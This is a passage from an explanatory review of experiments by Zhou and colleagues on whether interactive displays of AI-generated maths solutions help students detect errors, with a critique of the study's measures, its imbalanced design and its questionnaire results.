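| Average time per solution | 64.7 s | 59.5 s | 60.1 s | 57.9 s |

Every interactive display was reliably better than plain text on the first two measures. The interactive displays didn't differ reliably from one another in how accurately students judged the solutions, and none of the differences in time between individual displays was reliable. The paper prints the same overall test statistic for accuracy, finding the faulty step and time, which is very unlikely, so at least two of the values are probably misprints. The comparisons between individual displays use separate tests.

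Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on the first measure, more than any group achieved. The second measure is more convincing because naming the right step takes more than general suspicion. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides almost no evidence on whether the displays also lead people to reject good answers. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and explain that a balanced test would have needed 18 solutions per student, which they thought would be too tiring.

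Colouring the facts was associated with worse error detection in one experiment and better detection in the other. Besides colouring the facts, the interactive displays separated the steps, and the graph also showed how each result depended on earlier ones. A reader who follows the arrows to the festival's missing sum might notice that no arrow leads there from the club's 84 yen.

The conditions also differed in ways that could matter as much as the displays. Zhou and colleagues set no time limit and made students locate each error. Almost all the solutions their students saw were wrong, so they had good reason to keep looking, whereas only about half the answers were wrong for the students who saw highlights. People who use a good model see mostly right answers and may become less watchful. An experiment with one wrong answer in ten or twenty would be closer to ordinary use, though it would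 need many more participants to measure how often they miss errors.

Neither experiment tested learning. In Zhou and colleagues' questionnaire, though, the written steps shown one at a time were the most popular format for studying maths in future, and the graph got the highest ratings for understanding.
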